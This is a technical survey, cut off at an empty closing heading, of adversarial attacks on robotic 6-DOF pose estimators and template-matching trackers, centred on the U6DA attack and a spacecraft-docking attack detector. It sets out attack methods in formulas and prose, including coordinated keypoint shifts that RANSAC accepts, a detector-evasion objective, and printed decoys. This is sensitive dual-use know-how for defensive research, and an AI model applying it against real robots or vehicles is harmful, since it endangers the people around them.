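# Adversarial robustness of 6-DOF object pose estimation and template matching

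## How robots estimate an object's pose, and what an attack on it means

Six-degree-of-freedom (6-DOF) object pose estimation means working out, from a camera image or depth scan, where a known object is and which way it faces. The pose is six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Robots use the pose to place a gripper on a part, augmented-reality headsets use it to draw assembly hints over a real object, and self-driving cars use it to plan around nearby vehicles. Many systems start with a 3D model of the object, or a set of views of it, and search for the position and rotation at which the model fits the image or scan.

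Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone has designed its input to make it fail. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, where pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change the predicted label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked pose estimation from a single colour image in *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation*, and knew of no earlier attack on that task. Other researchers have attacked pose estimators and related systems with printed patterns, reshaped objects, false sensor points and poisoned training data.

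### The pose and its assumptions

The stored model is usually a mesh, a surface of small triangles whose corners have coordinates in a frame fixed to the object. The pose consists of a rotation matrix R and a translation vector t, which together carry each model point x into the coordinate frame of the camera:

x → Rx + t, with RᵀR = I and det R = 1

A rotation matrix has nine entries, but the constraints on them leave three degrees of freedom, and the translation t adds three more. A camera with focal length f (in pixels) and image centre (a, b) records the point (X, Y, Z) = Rx + t at the pixel (fX/Z + a, fY/Z + b). Each candidate pose therefore determines an outline of the object, which an estimator can compare with the one in the actual image.

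A parametric object representation consists of a fixed model and a few free parameters. It is compact because it leaves out a lot of detail, and it works only if the object is rigid, has the stored shape, and has been correctly identified by the system.

An object must be rigid to have a 6-DOF pose. As Hodaň (2021) explains in *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects*, a rigid object keeps its size and shape under force, so a rotation R and a translation t describe its placement completely. A half-open pair of pliers has no correct R and t relative to a mesh of closed pliers. The same is true of a dented can or a part from a different production run, because the six pose parameters cannot represent the difference between the real surface and the stored one.

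A pose estimator often receives the object's identity as an input. In 6D localisation, the method is given a list of the objects present in the image, while 6D detection provides no such list. Industrial parts are easy to mistake for one another. *T-LESS* (Hodaň, Haluza and colleagues, 2017) presents thirty electrical parts with little texture or distinctive colour, some of which are pieces of others. Object 9 consists of three copies of object 10 side by side, so a model of object 10 fits well at three places inside it. In all these cases, a typical estimator still returns the six numbers that describe a pose.

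### Four ways to find the pose

Most recent systems first draw a box or mask around the object in the 2D image, then estimate the pose from that region only. This first stage is a weak point even without an attacker. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree et al., 2025) describes it as the main bottleneck for objects not seen in training. The best 2D detector for such objects reached an average precision of 52.0, compared with 79.8 for objects that the detector had trained on.

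Template matching compares the image region with stored views and keeps the best match. Each view is stored with the pose from which it was photographed or rendered, so the best match gives a rough pose. The views must be closely spaced. For most T-LESS objects, Hodaň, Haluza and colleagues recorded 1,296 training images per sensor, at 18 elevations and 72 azimuths. Search time grows in proportion to the number of views, and Hodaň notes that background clutter and partial occlusion disturb the match. Render-and-compare, used by the well-known MegaPose, is the form of template matching that most resembles fitting: the system renders the mesh at its current guess, compares the rendering with the image, corrects the guess and renders again. WAPR.v2, a recent method described in BOP (2026), starts from 24 evenly spread poses, corrects each five times, scores the results with a separate neural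 network and returns the highest-scoring pose. It therefore returns a wrong pose whenever that pose scores higher than the right one, even if both fit poorly.

Keypoint methods choose a handful of points on the model in advance, such as the corners of its bounding box, and train a network to find them in the image. In PVNet, a well-known example, every pixel on the object votes for the direction of each keypoint, which lets the network locate keypoints hidden by another object. The result is a list of pairs, each a 3D point xᵢ on the model and a 2D point uᵢ in the image. Perspective-n-Point (PnP) then computes the pose that best fits the pairs, typically by minimizing the sum of squared distances between each uᵢ and the projection of Rxᵢ + t. Three pairs allow up to four poses, and a fourth pair usually determines which is correct.

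A single badly wrong pair can throw such a fit far off, so most systems wrap PnP in RANSAC. This procedure draws a small random sample of pairs, computes a pose from it and counts how many of the other pairs agree with that pose to within a set tolerance. It repeats this many times and keeps the pose with the most agreement. *Generative 6D Pose Estimation via Conditional Flow Matching* (Hamza, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic numbers for estimating how many wrong pairs RANSAC can withstand. Its method, Flose, matches 3D points to 3D points and draws three pairs at a time, a thousand times. On one standard dataset, only 18% of its pairs were accurate to within 0.5% of the object's diameter. At that share, a random triple is entirely right with probability 0.18³, or about 0.6%, so a thousand draws contain about six good triples, which is enough. If an attack cut the share to 5%,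 a thousand draws would contain 0.125 good triples on average, and most runs would contain none. An attacker can also leave many right pairs in place and add wrong ones that agree on a single wrong pose, because RANSAC selects a pose only by how many pairs agree with it.

Dense coordinate methods use every pixel of the object instead of a few keypoints. For each pixel, the network predicts the matching 3D point on the model, and PnP with RANSAC computes the pose from these hundreds or thousands of pairs. CDPN and Pix2Pose work this way, as does the first stage of FRTPose-WAPR.v2. That method trains a small network for each new object in about four and a half minutes and, according to BOP's *Submission* page (2025), refines the PnP result in two rounds. With a depth camera, the pairs can link 3D points to 3D points, and a closed-form alignment replaces PnP. Dense prediction has trouble where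 several places on the model look the same. Hodaň points out that a network trained to predict one location may then return the average of the candidates, and the average of all points on a sphere is its centre, which is not on the surface.

In direct regression, a network outputs the pose itself. PoseCNN locates the object's centre in the image, estimates its distance from the camera and predicts its rotation as a quaternion, a four-number code for rotations. GDR-Net keeps the intermediate dense coordinates but replaces PnP with a small learned network, so the whole path from pixels to pose is differentiable. This simplifies training, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to find which pixels change the estimated pose. Hamza and colleagues see two weaknesses in direct regression: it lacks an explicit alignment between pixels and model points, and its training data usually include only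 one correct pose for symmetric objects that have several.

### How researchers score a pose, and which methods lead

Attack papers mostly report ADD, the average distance between model points under the true pose (R, t) and the same points under the estimate (R′, t′). For a model with m points,

ADD = (1/m) Σₓ ‖(Rx + t) − (R′x + t′)‖

An estimate counts as correct if its ADD is below 10% of the object's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its points. ADD accuracy is the share of test images with a correct estimate. If an estimator places an object 200 mm in diameter 15 mm too far to the left but gets its orientation right, every point is off by 15 mm. The ADD is therefore 15 mm, which is below the 20 mm limit, so the estimate counts as correct.

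Because ADD accuracy uses a fixed error limit, a drop in it shows how often an attack pushed the error past that limit, but gives little indication of how far the object appeared to move. For this object, an attack that raises the error from 15 mm to 21 mm in every image cuts ADD accuracy from 100% to zero, while one that raises it from 2 mm to 19 mm leaves accuracy at 100%.

ADD also punishes harmless errors on symmetric objects. If a plain cylinder turns about its own axis, nobody can see the difference, yet its points have all moved. ADD-S corrects for this by comparing each point with the nearest point of the model in the estimated pose:

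ADD-S = (1/m) Σₓ minᵧ ‖(Rx + t) − (R′y + t′)‖

where y also runs over the model's points. The price is leniency. For a mug with its handle on the wrong side, most of the surface still has a near neighbour, so ADD-S stays small even though a robot reaching for the handle would close its gripper on air.

BOP (Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation), the field's main public benchmark, has run competitions since 2017. It uses three other measures: the largest distance between model surfaces in 3D, the largest distance in the image, and the mismatch of the visible surface. The first two account for the object's known symmetries. For each measure, BOP computes the share of objects with a correct pose at several thresholds, then averages the results into one score from 0 to 1, called average recall (AR).

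By that score, Flose is the best method for objects seen in training, at 0.865 on seven core datasets. SCFlow follows at 0.860 and GPose2023 at 0.856 on BOP's leaderboard. Flose does not fit neatly into any one family. Its network starts from random noise and moves points step by step towards the places on the model where the observed points belong. RANSAC then extracts a rigid motion, and Iterative Closest Point (ICP) refines it by repeatedly pairing nearest points and realigning the two clouds. *Foundational feature fusion for conditional flow matching in 6D pose estimation* (2026) describes a newer method, FunFlow6D, that also ends with RANSAC and ICP.

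For objects that are new to the method, which gets a 3D model and at most five minutes to prepare, BOP ranks WAPR.v2 first with a score of 0.845. FRTPose-WAPR.v2, an entry in the 2025 challenge, scores 0.844. They take about 51 and 213 seconds per image, respectively. A faster variant, WAPR.v2.1, scores 0.806 and takes 0.7 seconds, which is closer to the speed a working robot needs. Render-and-compare methods are thus at or near the top for new objects, often using a dense coordinate network to estimate the starting pose.

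All of these leading methods use depth as well as colour. Co-op, the best colour-only method with scores on all seven datasets, reaches 0.682 on unseen objects. An attack that alters only the colour image leaves the leading methods' depth data intact, so results against colour-only estimators may not apply to them.

In 2025 the BOP challenge added three datasets of industrial parts, the setting closest to a factory robot, and allowed methods to combine several camera views (BOP, 2025). In BOP's table for unseen industrial parts, the multi-view method 3PT-Pose leads with an average precision of 0.881, while the best single-view method with scores on all three datasets has 0.714. For parts seen in training, the corresponding figures in BOP's results are 0.841 and 0.770. Extra views should make some attacks harder, since a pattern that misleads one camera has to mislead the others in a consistent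 way. The 2026 challenge, hosted by the R6D workshop, is about finding objects from a description in words (R6D, 2026), so the 2025 round remains the latest on pose estimation.

The benchmark's test images contain clutter, occlusion and changing light, but nothing designed to mislead an estimator, so a high AR is not evidence of robustness to attack. Most of the evidence on attacks also concerns older systems. Zhang and colleagues attacked PVNet, CDPN and GDR-Net, which all use only colour images; PVNet and CDPN date from 2019.

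### From pose to grasp

A robot arm needs to know where to put its gripper relative to its own base, and the pose supplies one link in that chain. If each T is a 4 × 4 matrix that holds a rotation and a translation, then

T(base ← grasp) = T(base ← camera) · T(camera ← object) · T(object ← grasp)

The first factor on the right-hand side comes from calibration, which measures where the camera sits relative to the arm. The last comes from the stored model, where an engineer or a planning program has recorded a good place to hold the object, expressed in the object's own frame. Only the middle factor, the estimated pose, comes from the current image.

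A 15 mm error in the estimated position puts the gripper 15 mm off. The displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance from the rotation axis. If the estimate is wrong by 10 degrees, a grasp point 100 mm from the axis moves by 2 · 100 · sin 5°, about 17 mm, and the gripper is also tilted by 10 degrees. On an object 200 mm across, with no point further than 100 mm from the axis, that estimate still counts as correct under ADD, because every point moves less than the 20 mm threshold. With this error, a gripper with 5 mm of clearance on each side would hit the object, but a suction cup on a broad flat face might hold.

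The chain can also fail when the pose estimate is correct. If the real object's handle is thicker than the mesh's or in a different place, T(object ← grasp) is wrong, and improving R and t will not fix it. An attacker who wants the robot to drop the part therefore does not need to change the pose estimate, and a study that measures only pose error will not detect such an attack.

### What an attacker controls and knows

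Attackers have the finest control when they change pixels directly, either in the image file or on the link between camera and computer. Researchers usually limit these attacks with a perturbation budget ε, the maximum change allowed to any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. The object still matches its model, but the altered pixels corrupt the computation that fits the model to the image.

An attacker without access to the data has to work in the scene. They can change an object's texture with stickers or paint. Changing its shape makes the stored model wrong, so even a perfect fit can lead to a bad grasp. The attacker can also change the object's surroundings, for instance by putting a poster behind it or a second object beside it. Against depth cameras and lidar (laser scanners), the attacker can add, move or remove points in the point cloud, the set of 3D points that the sensor measures.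 Someone who contributes images to the training set can plant a backdoor long before the robot starts work. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger object is in view.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the target network and its parameters, so they can compute how the output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, they lack this access and either query the system and observe its outputs, or compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues regard the white-box setting as unrealistic for many applications, where an outsider sees only outputs. White-box testing is still useful to a defender, because a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less.

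The basic white-box tool is the gradient-sign step. Let L(I) be a loss that grows as the network's output for image I departs from the truth. The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to every pixel value and updates the image:

Iₖ₊₁ = clip_ε( Iₖ + α · sign(∇L(Iₖ)) )

Each value moves up or down by the same amount α, according to the sign of its gradient, and the clipping keeps it within ε of its original value. One step with α = ε gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method, but several smaller steps usually make a stronger attack. The method uses the sign because the budget limits the change to each value separately. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at value i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, which gives a rise of ε Σ|gᵢ|. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values,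 and tiny effects from that many values can add up to a large rise in the loss.

PnP with RANSAC interrupts this calculation because random sampling and counting have no useful gradient. The network before RANSAC is still differentiable, however, so an attacker who has it can push the predicted keypoints or coordinates away from their true places without differentiating the final pose. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that white-box attacks on such pipelines are impossible is therefore too strong. The attacker does lose direct control over the final pose, because RANSAC may discard the displaced points.

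A pattern computed for one exact image rarely survives printing. The camera moves, the light changes, the printer shifts the colours, and the carefully chosen pixel values are gone. Expectation over transformation deals with this by optimising the pattern δ for its average effect over many conditions τ, such as viewpoints, distances and lights:

maximise over δ: E_τ [ L( f(g(δ, τ)), P_τ ) ]

Here g(δ, τ) is the image of the scene with the pattern in it under conditions τ, f is the estimator, P_τ is the true pose under those conditions, and L measures the error of f's estimate relative to P_τ. In practice, the attacker draws a batch of random conditions, renders the scene under each, averages the gradients, updates the pattern and repeats. Physical limits, such as the area of the sticker and the colours a printer can produce, replace the budget ε.

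An object's class stays the same from every viewpoint, but its true pose relative to the camera changes whenever the camera moves, which is why P_τ depends on τ. An attacker who only wants a wrong pose can maximise the error in any direction, but one who wants the gripper to land 30 mm to the left must produce the same offset in the object's frame from every viewpoint. That is much harder to do with a single printed pattern. Averaging over viewpoints can also hide those where the pattern has no effect, so a reported success rate means little without the range of distances, angles and lighting it covers.

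## Small pixel changes computed on a segmentation network

An attacker who can alter the image file can mislead a pose estimator without access to the estimator itself. In March 2022, Zhang and colleagues described the Unified 6D Pose Estimation Attack (U6DA), which computes small pixel changes on a segmentation network, a model that only marks the pixels belonging to an object. The altered images also misled three pose estimators. Direct regression, keypoint and dense coordinate methods all must find the object and its outline before they work out a pose, so Zhang and colleagues expected an error at that stage to affect all three types of method.

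U6DA was presented as the first adversarial attack on deep 6D pose networks, but *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems* (Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues, 2022), presented at a conference the same month, also described attacks on a network that estimates a spacecraft's pose. Among later papers, *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) misleads camera pose estimation with patterned backgrounds, *6DAttack* (2025) plants backdoors in object pose estimators, and *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) works towards guarantees for the basic keypoint pipeline.

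### How U6DA alters an image

The surrogate model is a UNet, a common segmentation network. Zhang and colleagues trained it on LINEMOD, a standard dataset of colour and depth images of 13 objects, which they also used to test the pose estimators. The attacker therefore needs labelled images of the same objects.

U6DA starts by computing an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that matter most to the segmentation. It uses a technique called Seg-Grad-CAM. Inside the UNet are feature maps Aᵏ, grids of numbers that respond to different visual patterns. Each one gets a weight:

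wₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂Y/∂Aᵏᵤᵥ

Here Y is the network's total score for the object over a chosen set of output pixels, and the sum runs over all N positions (u, v) in the feature map. A feature map has a large weight if raising its values would raise the object's score. The attention map is the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

M = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The attacker then makes a copy of the clean image's attention map and moves it by 110 to 160 pixels in both width and height, in randomly chosen directions. The images are 640 by 480 pixels, so this is a large displacement. The loss is the sum of absolute differences between the current attention map and the shifted copy:

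L = ‖M_adv − M_shifted‖₁

A low loss means that the network's attention has moved to the wrong place, so U6DA changes the pixels to reduce it:

gₖ₊₁ = gₖ + ∇L(Iₖ) / ‖∇L(Iₖ)‖₁

Iₖ₊₁ = clip_ε( Iₖ − α · sign(gₖ₊₁) )

The running sum g, called momentum, carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones, so one unusual gradient has less influence. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of ε = 16, which they say researchers generally consider imperceptible. They took five steps of α = 16/5 = 3.2, so a pixel value changes by the full 16 only if all five steps push it the same way.

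They chose these settings by attacking images of one object, a bench vise, and measuring the ADD accuracy of PVNet, the keypoint estimator, which was 99.52% on clean images. Attacks computed on UNet cut it to 19.65%, and those computed on DeepLabV3, another segmentation network, cut it to 16.27%. But DeepLabV3 took 3.24 seconds per step, compared with 0.08 for UNet. Even with UNet, five steps take 0.4 seconds, which is too slow to alter every frame of an ordinary video stream as it arrives. Using more surrogates did not reliably help, and a combination of four left accuracy at 40.69%.

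Shifting the attention map appears to make the attack more effective. When Zhang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM, an established momentum attack, on the same UNet, PVNet still got 51.93% of the bench vise images right. The comparison may favour U6DA, because they had tuned U6DA on this object and this estimator.

### What happened to the pose estimates

The full test covered all 13 objects. The table gives mean ADD accuracy in percent, including results for three estimators that use depth as well as colour.

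| Estimator | Input | Clean images | After U6DA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GDR-Net | colour | 93.69 | 0.35 |
| CDPN | colour | 88.85 | 11.05 |
| PVNet | colour | 85.34 | 18.60 |
| FFB6D | colour and depth | 99.78 | 89.45 |
| PVN3D | colour and depth | 99.32 | 93.05 |
| DenseFusion | colour and depth | 95.34 | 94.79 |

GDR-Net, the direct regression method, got no poses right for 11 of the 13 objects. Results for the other two colour-only estimators varied widely. For example, PVNet's accuracy fell to 0.19% on the driller but only to 41.47% on the iron.

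Zhang and colleagues suggest that GDR-Net suffered most because it maps the image directly to a pose, so a small change in the input can greatly distort the output. In the networks' intermediate outputs, GDR-Net's object masks became ragged, while PVNet's mask and keypoint directions moved and deformed slightly. The test included only one estimator from each family, so it cannot show whether direct regression is generally weaker.

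### Why RANSAC does not remove the error

RANSAC can reject pairs that disagree with the rest, but it has no way to recognise an error that all the pairs share. Suppose an attack moves every predicted keypoint 20 pixels to the right. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the object is centred 900 mm from the camera, this matches a sideways movement of

20 · 900 / 600 = 30 mm

The match is approximate, because near points move further in the image than far ones. For an object 200 mm across, a 30 mm movement shifts points at a depth of 800 mm by 22.5 pixels and points at 1,000 mm by 18 pixels, so each keypoint is within 2.5 pixels of where the wrong pose would put it. With a tolerance of 3 pixels, RANSAC would accept every pair and return a pose about 30 mm off, which exceeds the 20 mm limit for an object of this size.

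PVNet's displaced masks and keypoint directions fit this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues show them for only two objects. They also do not report how many pairs RANSAC accepted. If the attack scattered the keypoints, few pairs would agree and a robot could reject the estimate, but counting pairs would not reveal the attack if most agreed on the wrong pose.

### Whether RANSAC rules out white-box attacks

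Zhang and colleagues used a surrogate partly because they believed that RANSAC makes white-box attacks impossible. But GDR-Net has no RANSAC stage, and in the other two estimators the network before RANSAC is still differentiable. If uᵢ(I) is the predicted position of keypoint i in image I, the attacker can choose a displacement d and solve

minimise over δ: Σᵢ ‖uᵢ(I + δ) − (uᵢ(I) + d)‖², with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

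This moves all the keypoints together, the kind of error that RANSAC accepts. PVNet needs a small adjustment because it uses RANSAC to find the keypoints too. The attacker can train the perturbation to turn each object pixel p's vote for a keypoint u into the unit vector towards u + d:

(u + d − p) / ‖u + d − p‖

These vectors come straight from the network, so the attacker can compute their gradients.

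Gradients can also pass through PnP itself, as Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, demonstrated on a related task. Their system finds the four corners of a runway in an aircraft's camera image and uses PnP to compute the aircraft's position. For the attack, they replaced the usual solver with BPnP, a differentiable version. PnP looks for the pose y that minimises the squared image error E(y, u) for keypoints u. At the minimum, the derivative of E with respect to y is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how the pose responds to a small movement of the keypoints:

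dy/du = −(∂²E/∂y²)⁻¹ · ∂²E/∂y∂u

BPnP was nearly as accurate as the usual solver when the corner positions were correct, with a median position error of 69.9 m compared with 69.6 m. With corners predicted by the network, the errors were 238.0 m for BPnP and 201.3 m for the usual solver.

Even with these gradients, Theau and Ducoffe's search found less severe failures than random sampling did. But they varied only the camera's roll angle and the image contrast, and random sampling covers one or two parameters well. It would be far less effective over the hundreds of thousands of values in an image. Their pipeline shows that gradients can pass through PnP, but it had no RANSAC stage, so it does not test a full white-box attack on an estimator such as PVNet.

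### Depth data and photorealistic training

The three estimators that use depth degraded much less on average, but two of them dropped sharply on some objects. FFB6D fell from 98.76% to 51.71% on the ape figure, and PVN3D from 99.30% to 49.85% on the driller. DenseFusion never lost more than 2.6 percentage points on any object.

U6DA did not alter the depth readings, and an attacker who also changed those might do more damage. It computed the perturbation on a colour segmentation network, without using the depth-based estimators' gradients. The results therefore show how well the attack transfers to those estimators, and a white-box attack on their colour input could be stronger.

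Evidence from object recognition makes that a serious possibility. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier that combines colour and depth. Attacks on the colour channel alone could easily defeat it when they were optimised against the classifier itself. The network's colour-processing layers also differed more from one another than its depth-processing layers did. The researchers take this as a sign that colour makes the learned function more complex and more sensitive to small changes. The result may not carry over to pose estimators, because they can use depth to measure position directly, whereas a classifier outputs a label.

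Training GDR-Net with photorealistic renderings instead of ordinary synthetic images made it more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions, both also trained on real photographs, on LINEMOD Occlusion, in which other objects partly hide the targets. The version trained with the renderings, which simulate how light behaves, had a mean accuracy of 56.15% on clean images, compared with 47.39% for the other. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 17.28% at ε = 8 and 5.44% at ε = 16, while the other version scored 24.89% and 9.57%.

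Zhang and colleagues call the disadvantage consistent. It appeared for all eight objects at ε = 8, but at ε = 16 the photorealistic version did better on the egg box (14.86% against 3.93%) and very slightly better on the driller. The cause of the disadvantage is unclear. Training on the renderings may have made GDR-Net more fragile, or it may have made the network rely on features more like the UNet's, so that this particular attack transferred better. A white-box attack on both versions would help separate these explanations.

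### JPEG compression as a defence

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on the attacked bench vise images, where PVNet's accuracy was 19.65%. JPEG compression, which might remove an adversarial perturbation because it discards fine detail, lowered the accuracy to 1.74%. Pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with nearby ones, raised it only to 20.25%. They concluded that traditional defences based on removing noise do not work against U6DA.

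The JPEG result does not support that conclusion, because the paper does not report PVNet's accuracy on clean images compressed in the same way. If that accuracy were also close to zero, the compression itself would be the problem, and the test would not show whether it removes the perturbation. If accuracy stayed near 99%, compression would be making the attack stronger. Both tests also covered only one object and one estimator.

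Zhang and colleagues applied U6DA to the whole LINEMOD test set to help others test defences, and named the result U6DA-Linemod. Researchers can use it in place of the original images to compare estimators on identical attacks. Because the images are fixed, a high score shows resistance to perturbations computed on this UNet, but not to an attacker who knows the defence and designs the perturbation to defeat it.

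### Detecting attacks during spacecraft docking

Another approach is to leave the image unchanged and raise an alarm if it appears to have been attacked. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, built such a detector for a spacecraft approaching a satellite. Their pose network regresses the pose directly from a single colour image. On simulated images of the Jason-1 satellite, taken from 60 to 10 metres away, its average errors were 0.49 m and 0.68 degrees.

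They attacked it with single gradient-sign steps at five main strengths, from 0.01 to 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, these are about 3, 13, 26, 77 and 128, so the strongest are plainly visible and far above U6DA's 16. They also had a simple guidance program use the estimates to steer towards a point 10 metres from the satellite. At the weakest setting, the program always got within the one-metre tolerance, even after 20 attacked frames in a row. At 0.05, it missed if 15 attacked frames began at 30 metres or closer. Stronger attacks did not always do more harm, since the program missed in 10 of the 24 combinations of starting distance and duration at 0.05 but in only 2 at 0.1.

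The detector examines how the network arrived at its estimate, using Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Here the members are the 1,000 values in a late layer of the pose network, and the winnings are one of its nine outputs, three for position and six that encode rotation. For output k, the contributions φⱼₖ add up approximately to the difference between the current output and its average over a set of reference images:

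Σⱼ φⱼₖ ≈ fₖ(I) − mean(fₖ)

An attacked image may produce a believable pose through an unusual pattern of contributions. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to distinguish the patterns of attacked images from those of normal ones. They used 15,000 examples from normal images and 15,000 from attacked images, split equally among the five attack strengths.

They report that the detector classified 99.21% of frames correctly on three simulated approaches, although the individual results in their table average 99.52%. For photographs of a scale model in the laboratory, they report 96.29%, although the individual results average 97.78%. The weakest attack was the hardest to detect in these photographs, at 90.44%. All these figures count both missed attacks and false alarms as errors, but the two have different consequences for a docking spacecraft. At 99.21% accuracy,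 an approach with 2,500 frames would contain about 20 wrong decisions.

Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They trained and tested it on the same kind of attack at the same strengths. An informed attacker could look for a perturbation that increases the pose error while keeping the detector's alarm score D low:

maximise over δ: L_pose(I + δ) − λ · D(I + δ), with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

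The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Other attacks, such as U6DA's five-step method, might also leave patterns that the detector has not learned. Zheng and colleagues did test a detector for their object classifier against perturbations designed to get past it. Their detector rejects an image if its features lie too far from those typical of the predicted class, and it still improved robustness in this test.

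The docking detector was also less accurate against a physical attack. The European Space Agency's project summary, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), reports that accuracy fell to 80% when the researchers projected the perturbation onto the model spacecraft. Lighting and the camera's image processing may have changed the pattern. After an alarm, the spacecraft still lacks a trustworthy pose, and Wang and colleagues name correcting the estimate after detection as an open problem.

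In *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations*, Khalil, Wang and Aouf (2026), from the same London group, later tried a different kind of estimator that uses keypoints, PnP and RANSAC. They cite the vulnerability of direct regression to adversarial attacks as one reason. The U6DA results give that choice some support, since PVNet, which also uses keypoints, PnP and RANSAC, kept more of its accuracy than GDR-Net. But PVNet still lost nearly four-fifths of its correct estimates.

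## Printed patterns that defeat template matching in visual trackers

U6DA alters the image file, but an attacker who cannot do that can still display a printed pattern on a poster, an umbrella or a patch stuck to an object. Researchers have tried all three against visual trackers, which follow one object through a video by comparing each new frame with an earlier view of it. Trackers output a box around the object but not its rotation, so they are not pose estimators. Like template-based pose estimators, however, they compare a stored view with the current image.

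### Comparing pixel values

The simplest form of template matching slides a small image over a larger one and computes a similarity score at each position. The usual score is normalised cross-correlation, the form of correlation that *Fast Normalized Cross-Correlation* calls preferred in template matching. If the template has pixel values tᵢ with mean t̄, and the image region under it has values xᵢ with mean x̄, then

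NCC = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² )

The score runs from −1 to 1. If the light changes so that every xᵢ becomes a·xᵢ + b with a > 0, subtracting the mean removes b, and a cancels because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally. Such changes in brightness and contrast therefore do not affect the score.

Take a template of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), and an image region (5, 5, 9, 9). Subtracting the means gives (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). The numerator is 4 and the denominator is √(1 · 16) = 4, so the score is 1. The region (0, 1, 0, 1) has the same values as the template in a different order, but after subtracting the means, its products with the template sum to 0, so it scores 0.

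A template matcher can miss an object repainted in a new pattern, and it gives a printed photograph of the original a perfect score of 1 wherever the print hangs. The attacker needs only a picture of the object, not gradients or access to the system. The real object rarely scores exactly 1 because its angle and shadows differ slightly from those in the template, so a good print at the right size and angle can outscore it.

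Normalised cross-correlation allows only for linear changes of tone. *Matching by Tone Mapping*, by Hel-Or, Hel-Or and David, extends it to non-linear changes. Its measure can match the template (0, 1, 2) to the region (1, 0, 1), because each old tone becomes a single new tone, although their normalised cross-correlation is 0. It cannot match (0, 0, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 0, 1), because the tone 0 would have to become both 0 and 1.

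### Matching edges and surface directions

LINEMOD, a method from the early 2010s for objects with little texture, does not compare pixel values. Hinterstoisser, Holzer and colleagues, in *Multimodal Templates for Real-Time Detection of Texture-less Objects in Heavily Cluttered Scenes*, stored the directions of edges in the colour image and the surface normals, the directions in which the surface faces, from a depth camera. A template is a list P of such features, each at a position r. Its score at image position c is

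E(c) = Σ_{r∈P} max_{t near c+r} f( O(r), I(t) )

O(r) is the stored direction and I(t) is the observed one, both as unit vectors. For normals, f is their dot product; for edges, it is the absolute value of the dot product. The maximum lets each feature move by a few pixels. Edge strength does not affect the score once it passes a small threshold, so contrast hardly matters. Because of the absolute value, it also doesn't matter whether the background is darker or brighter than the object. Repainting the object with plain paint would therefore leave the score almost unchanged, as long as the outline still stood out.

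The score is a sum over features, so it falls in proportion to the share of them that an attacker spoils. LINEMOD still recognised objects with over 30% of their area covered. Drawing extra edges beside the outline would barely lower the score, because each feature is scored by its best match nearby. The attacker would have to paint the object in the colour of its background to hide its outline, or run strong stripes across it so that their direction dominates. If half of a template's features were edges, removing all of them would cut a perfect score of 100 to 50, well below the threshold of about 80 that separated right from wrong detections in the experiments.

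Faking an object is harder because a convincing decoy would need roughly the right shape as well as matching edges. A finely patterned poster contains edges in every direction within each small neighbourhood, so every edge feature can find a match, but the poster is flat and its surface normals all point the same way. Ordinary clutter similarly misled a version of the matcher that used edges alone. For a toy monkey, that version's best match was right in 50.8% of images and wrong in 49.1%. With surface normals added, the figures were 97.9% and 0.3%.

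A later version, described by Hinterstoisser, Lepetit and colleagues in *Model Based Training, Detection and Pose Estimation of Texture-Less 3D Objects*, rendered the templates from a 3D model, using 162 viewpoints on the upper hemisphere about 15 degrees apart. It also added two further checks. After a match, at least 70% of the checked pixels had to show the object's expected hue. ICP then refined the pose, and at least 70% of the pixels had to have the expected depth. Zhang and colleagues tested U6DA on the image set published with this work, also known as LINEMOD.

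These checks would reject many decoys, but the colour check gives an attacker an easy way to hide the real object. Covering more than 30% of the object's visible surface with stickers of another hue could make the system discard a correct match. The check also treats black as blue and white as yellow, so a black decoy could pass for a blue object.

### Matching learned features

Most of the trackers that researchers have attacked with printed patterns are Siamese trackers. They pass the template z and the search area x through the same neural network φ, which turns each into a grid of features with several channels. In the basic design, the tracker then slides one grid over the other:

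S(u, v) = Σ_{i,j,k} φ(z)[i, j, k] · φ(x)[u + i, v + j, k]

Here i and j run over positions in the template and k over channels. The sum is a cross-correlation like the one for pixels, but without normalisation. If the template has features (1, 2), an identical object scores 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, while a pattern with features (2, 4) scores 10. A pattern can therefore score higher than the object by producing stronger features, and it need not look like the object to a person.

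Later trackers such as SiamRPN++ and SiamMask pass the correlation result to other networks, which propose boxes and score them. These trackers also penalise sudden jumps between frames, so an attacker has to move or resize the box without triggering that penalty.

### Posters against GOTURN

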